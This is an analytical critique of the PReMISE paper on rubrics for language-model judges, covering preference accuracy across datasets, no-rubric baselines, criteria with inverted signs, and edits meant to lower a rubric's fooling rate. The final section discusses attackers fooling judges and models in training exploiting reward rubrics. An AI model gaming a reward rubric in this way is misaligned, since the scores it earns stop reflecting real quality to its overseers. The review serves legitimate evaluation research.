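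Auto-Rubric and AgentEval are both undominated in the PReMISE paper's table, meaning that no other rubric is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Auto-Rubric has the best flip rate, fooling rate and accuracy, and AgentEval has the best agreement. The figure caption that describes PReMISE's rubric as the only undominated one is therefore wrong. The paper's text makes a more defensible claim, that only PReMISE does reasonably well on applicability, specificity to its own dataset and effective dimensionality together. However, it is questionable whether specificity is desirable in a rubric meant to be reused.

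The averages also depend on weighting, because Roy and colleagues gave more weight to datasets for which a method produced more criteria. CritiQ produced ten criteria for Arena-Expert, nine for UltraFeedback and one for HH-RLHF, so its poor fit on HH-RLHF has little effect on its average. Its average cross-validated fit is 0.695, the highest of any source. With equal weights it would be 0.655, below AgentEval, AutoRule and the discovered PReMISE rubric.

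### The dataset matters more than the method

The next table shows accuracy averaged across the three judges, using the template in which they name a winner directly. The averages are recalculated from the published results.

| Rubric | HH-RLHF | Arena-Expert | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 58.1% | 69.9% | 82.2% |
| AgentEval | 62.4% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 81.9% |
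| Inverse Constitutional AI | 62.5% | 59.4% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| AutoRule | 62.7% | 57.9% | 69.6% | 81.1% |
| CritiQ | 63.0% | 57.5% | 69.3% | 80.3% |
| Auto-Rubric | 63.7% | 58.9% | 69.1% | 81.5% |
| PReMISE, discovered | 61.8% | 57.9% | 69.0% | 73.6% |
| PReMISE, reselected | 62.9% | 59.0% | 69.9% | 81.4% |

Accuracy differs by at most two points between rubrics on each dataset, except for the discovered PReMISE rubric on UltraFeedback. It differs more between datasets, and is 16 to 24 points higher on UltraFeedback than on Arena-Expert. The cross-validated fit of PReMISE's discovered rubrics also varies by dataset, from 0.804 on UltraFeedback to 0.581 on HH-RLHF. An average accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the datasets it covers.

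One possible reason is that UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. The judges are also language models, and may share GPT-4's standards more than those of crowdworkers or Arena voters. Xie and colleagues found some evidence that the AI labels are more uniform. Auto-Rubric's first-draft rubrics reproduced 93.9% of the UltraFeedback labels they were written to explain, compared with 86.1% of the human labels in HelpSteer3. After repeated revision, the figures rose to 99.2% and 95.8%.

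UltraFeedback's pairs may also be easier. Its responses come from models of very different ability, so one response in a pair will often be clearly worse. Asking people to relabel a few hundred pairs would help separate the two explanations. If the judges matched the new labels just as often, the pairs would be easy. If their accuracy fell towards the HelpSteer3 level, much of the 82% would reflect preferences the judges share with GPT-4.

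The dataset that supplies the test labels seems to matter much more than the one that supplies the criteria. Xie and colleagues learned one rubric from HelpSteer3 and another from UltraFeedback, then tested both on the same four benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the rubrics averaged 84.6% and 84.4%, respectively. The PReMISE audit tests each rubric only on the dataset it came from, so its results can't separate the two effects.

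Agreement between judges also depends on the dataset. It is highest on HH-RLHF for all six methods, with alphas from 0.61 to 0.81, even though judges there match the human labels less than 64% of the time. On UltraFeedback, where accuracy is highest, alpha is only 0.24 to 0.56. Judges may agree with each other on HH-RLHF because many pairs contain one response that is obviously more harmful, and may differ from the human labels because the crowdworkers followed their own ideas of what was helpful or harmless.

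CritiQ's rubric for HH-RLHF is an extreme case. Its only criterion, safety, passes all five structural checks and has an alpha of 0.752, but the safety scores predict the human choice only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

### Judges do as well without a rubric

The PReMISE paper's main comparison of methods omits the no-rubric baseline, which appears only in an appendix with the full results. The table omits DeepSeek-V3 with the second template because the judge often failed to return a readable verdict when that template contained no rubric. Each figure is an average over the four datasets.

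| Judge and template | No rubric | Auto-Rubric | PReMISE, reselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, direct verdict | 67.8% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K2.5, direct verdict | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K2.5, criteria first | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, direct verdict | 66.4% | 66.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, criteria first | 68.7% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Average | 68.7% | 68.7% | 68.5% |

The no-rubric baseline matches Auto-Rubric, the most accurate rubric source, and slightly beats the others on average. With Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge, the reselected PReMISE rubric lowers accuracy under both templates. Roy and colleagues acknowledge this and say adapting their rubrics to small judges remains an open problem. On the two larger judges, the rubric's advantage is at most 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

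The direct template probably explains much of this. It tells the judge that not every criterion applies and that it should decide which ones matter, so a judge can ignore a weak rubric. With CritiQ's safety criterion, for example, judges reached 63.0% on HH-RLHF, much better than the criterion's own 53.9% and almost the same as with no rubric.

The same is true of Auto-Rubric on UltraFeedback. Its criteria alone predict 70.5% of the labels, but DeepSeek-V3 picks the labelled winner in 81.9% of pairs with the rubric and 82.0% without it. Auto-Rubric's first place for accuracy therefore mostly reflects how little its criteria reduce the judge's accuracy. The cross-validated fit is a better test of the criteria, and on UltraFeedback it ranges from 0.66 for Inverse Constitutional AI to 0.82 for CritiQ.

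Xie and colleagues found that Auto-Rubric helped even with the same judge. The finished rubric raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 75.6% to 82.3%, and its average over four benchmarks from 82.5% to 86.3%. Most labels in these benchmarks have a checkable reason. By far the largest gain on RewardBench 2 was 25.5 points, on the Ties questions, which have several equally good answers. Accuracy rose 8.8 points on factual questions and less than one point on mathematics and on staying on topic. A broad rubric may help with particular kinds of prompt and still add nothing when the task is to predict which response a user voted for.

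### When following the rubric makes a judge worse

PReMISE's discovered rubric for UltraFeedback is the only clear case in the audit where a rubric changes the result. DeepSeek-V3's score falls from 82.0% without a rubric to 73.4% with this one. The rubric's criteria still carry information about the labels, since its cross-validated fit is 0.804.

The two results are compatible because the regression can give a criterion a negative weight. If the preferred responses tend to be longer and more elaborate, a low simplicity score is evidence that a response was preferred. But a judge reading the rubric treats simplicity as a virtue and picks the simpler response. Several of the discovered criteria reward the simplest possible structure, no extra details and nothing beyond the information the user provided.

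Reselection removes criteria that point the wrong way and brings DeepSeek-V3 back up to 82.7%. Across all judges and templates, it adds about 10.6 points on UltraFeedback but only one to two points on each of the other datasets. The overall improvement from 65.0% to 68.6% therefore comes mostly from UltraFeedback, where reselection mostly reverses losses that the rubric had caused. Reselection also lowers average structure from 4.21 to 3.83 and agreement from 0.531 to 0.499, and the criteria apply to fewer prompts.

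Anyone with labelled pairs can test a rubric before using it. If a regression on the criterion scores predicts the labels much better than a judge that reads the rubric, some criteria probably have the wrong sign. Comparing the judge's predictions with and without the rubric then shows whether the rubric makes them worse.

### Making a rubric harder to game

The discovered PReMISE rubrics are also fairly easy to game, with a fooling rate of 46.4%. Roy and colleagues reduce this rate by rewriting criteria instead of dropping them. A language model reads cases the judge got wrong and proposes edits from a fixed list of seven types. One type states when the criterion applies, and another caps the score if a response has a serious flaw. For instance, an edit to a factual accuracy criterion with a five-point scale might limit the score to 2 if the response makes any verifiably false claim. The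 edited criterion can't exceed 150 words, which stops the model from adding exceptions indefinitely.

An edit is kept only if it lowers the fooling rate on separate development data. The cautious version also requires that reliability on those data not get worse. The other version accepts whichever edit lowers the fooling rate most.

| PReMISE rubric | Fooling rate | Agreement (alpha) | Flip rate | Preference accuracy |
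|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered | 46.4% | 0.531 | 26.3% | 65.0% |
| Edited, cautious version | 36.0% | 0.519 | 27.4% | 64.9% |
| Edited for fooling rate alone | 29.9% | 0.488 | 31.3% | 64.8% |

The cautious version cuts the fooling rate by more than a fifth and barely affects anything else. Roy and colleagues call it a strict improvement on the discovered rubric, but agreement fell on all four datasets, by 0.010 to 0.018. The rule against losing reliability held on the development data but not quite on the final test. They also say that the fooling rate fell about eight times as much as agreement, but this ratio means little because the two measures have different units. Whether a 10-point drop in the fooling rate justifies losing 0.012 of alpha depends on the use. Resistance to gaming matters more in a rubric that supplies training rewards than in one used for a one-off comparison of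 finished models, because training constantly pushes the model to exploit the rubric.

More than a third of the attacks still succeed after the edits, and Roy and colleagues point out that a stronger attacker might succeed more often. The same attacker, judge and verifier also appear to have been used both to guide the edits and to measure the result, so the improvement may be smaller against a different attacker.

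Most teams would want to start from the reselected rubric because it is more accurate, but the cautious edits offer a worse trade-off there. They lower its fooling rate from 43.2% to 38.2%, half the improvement they bring to the discovered rubric, while agreement falls from 0.499 to 0.468. The edits chosen only for the fooling rate do better on both measures (33.7% and 0.474), so the cautious rule didn't protect reliability in this case. Roy and colleagues don't report how accurately judges choose between responses with either combined rubric.
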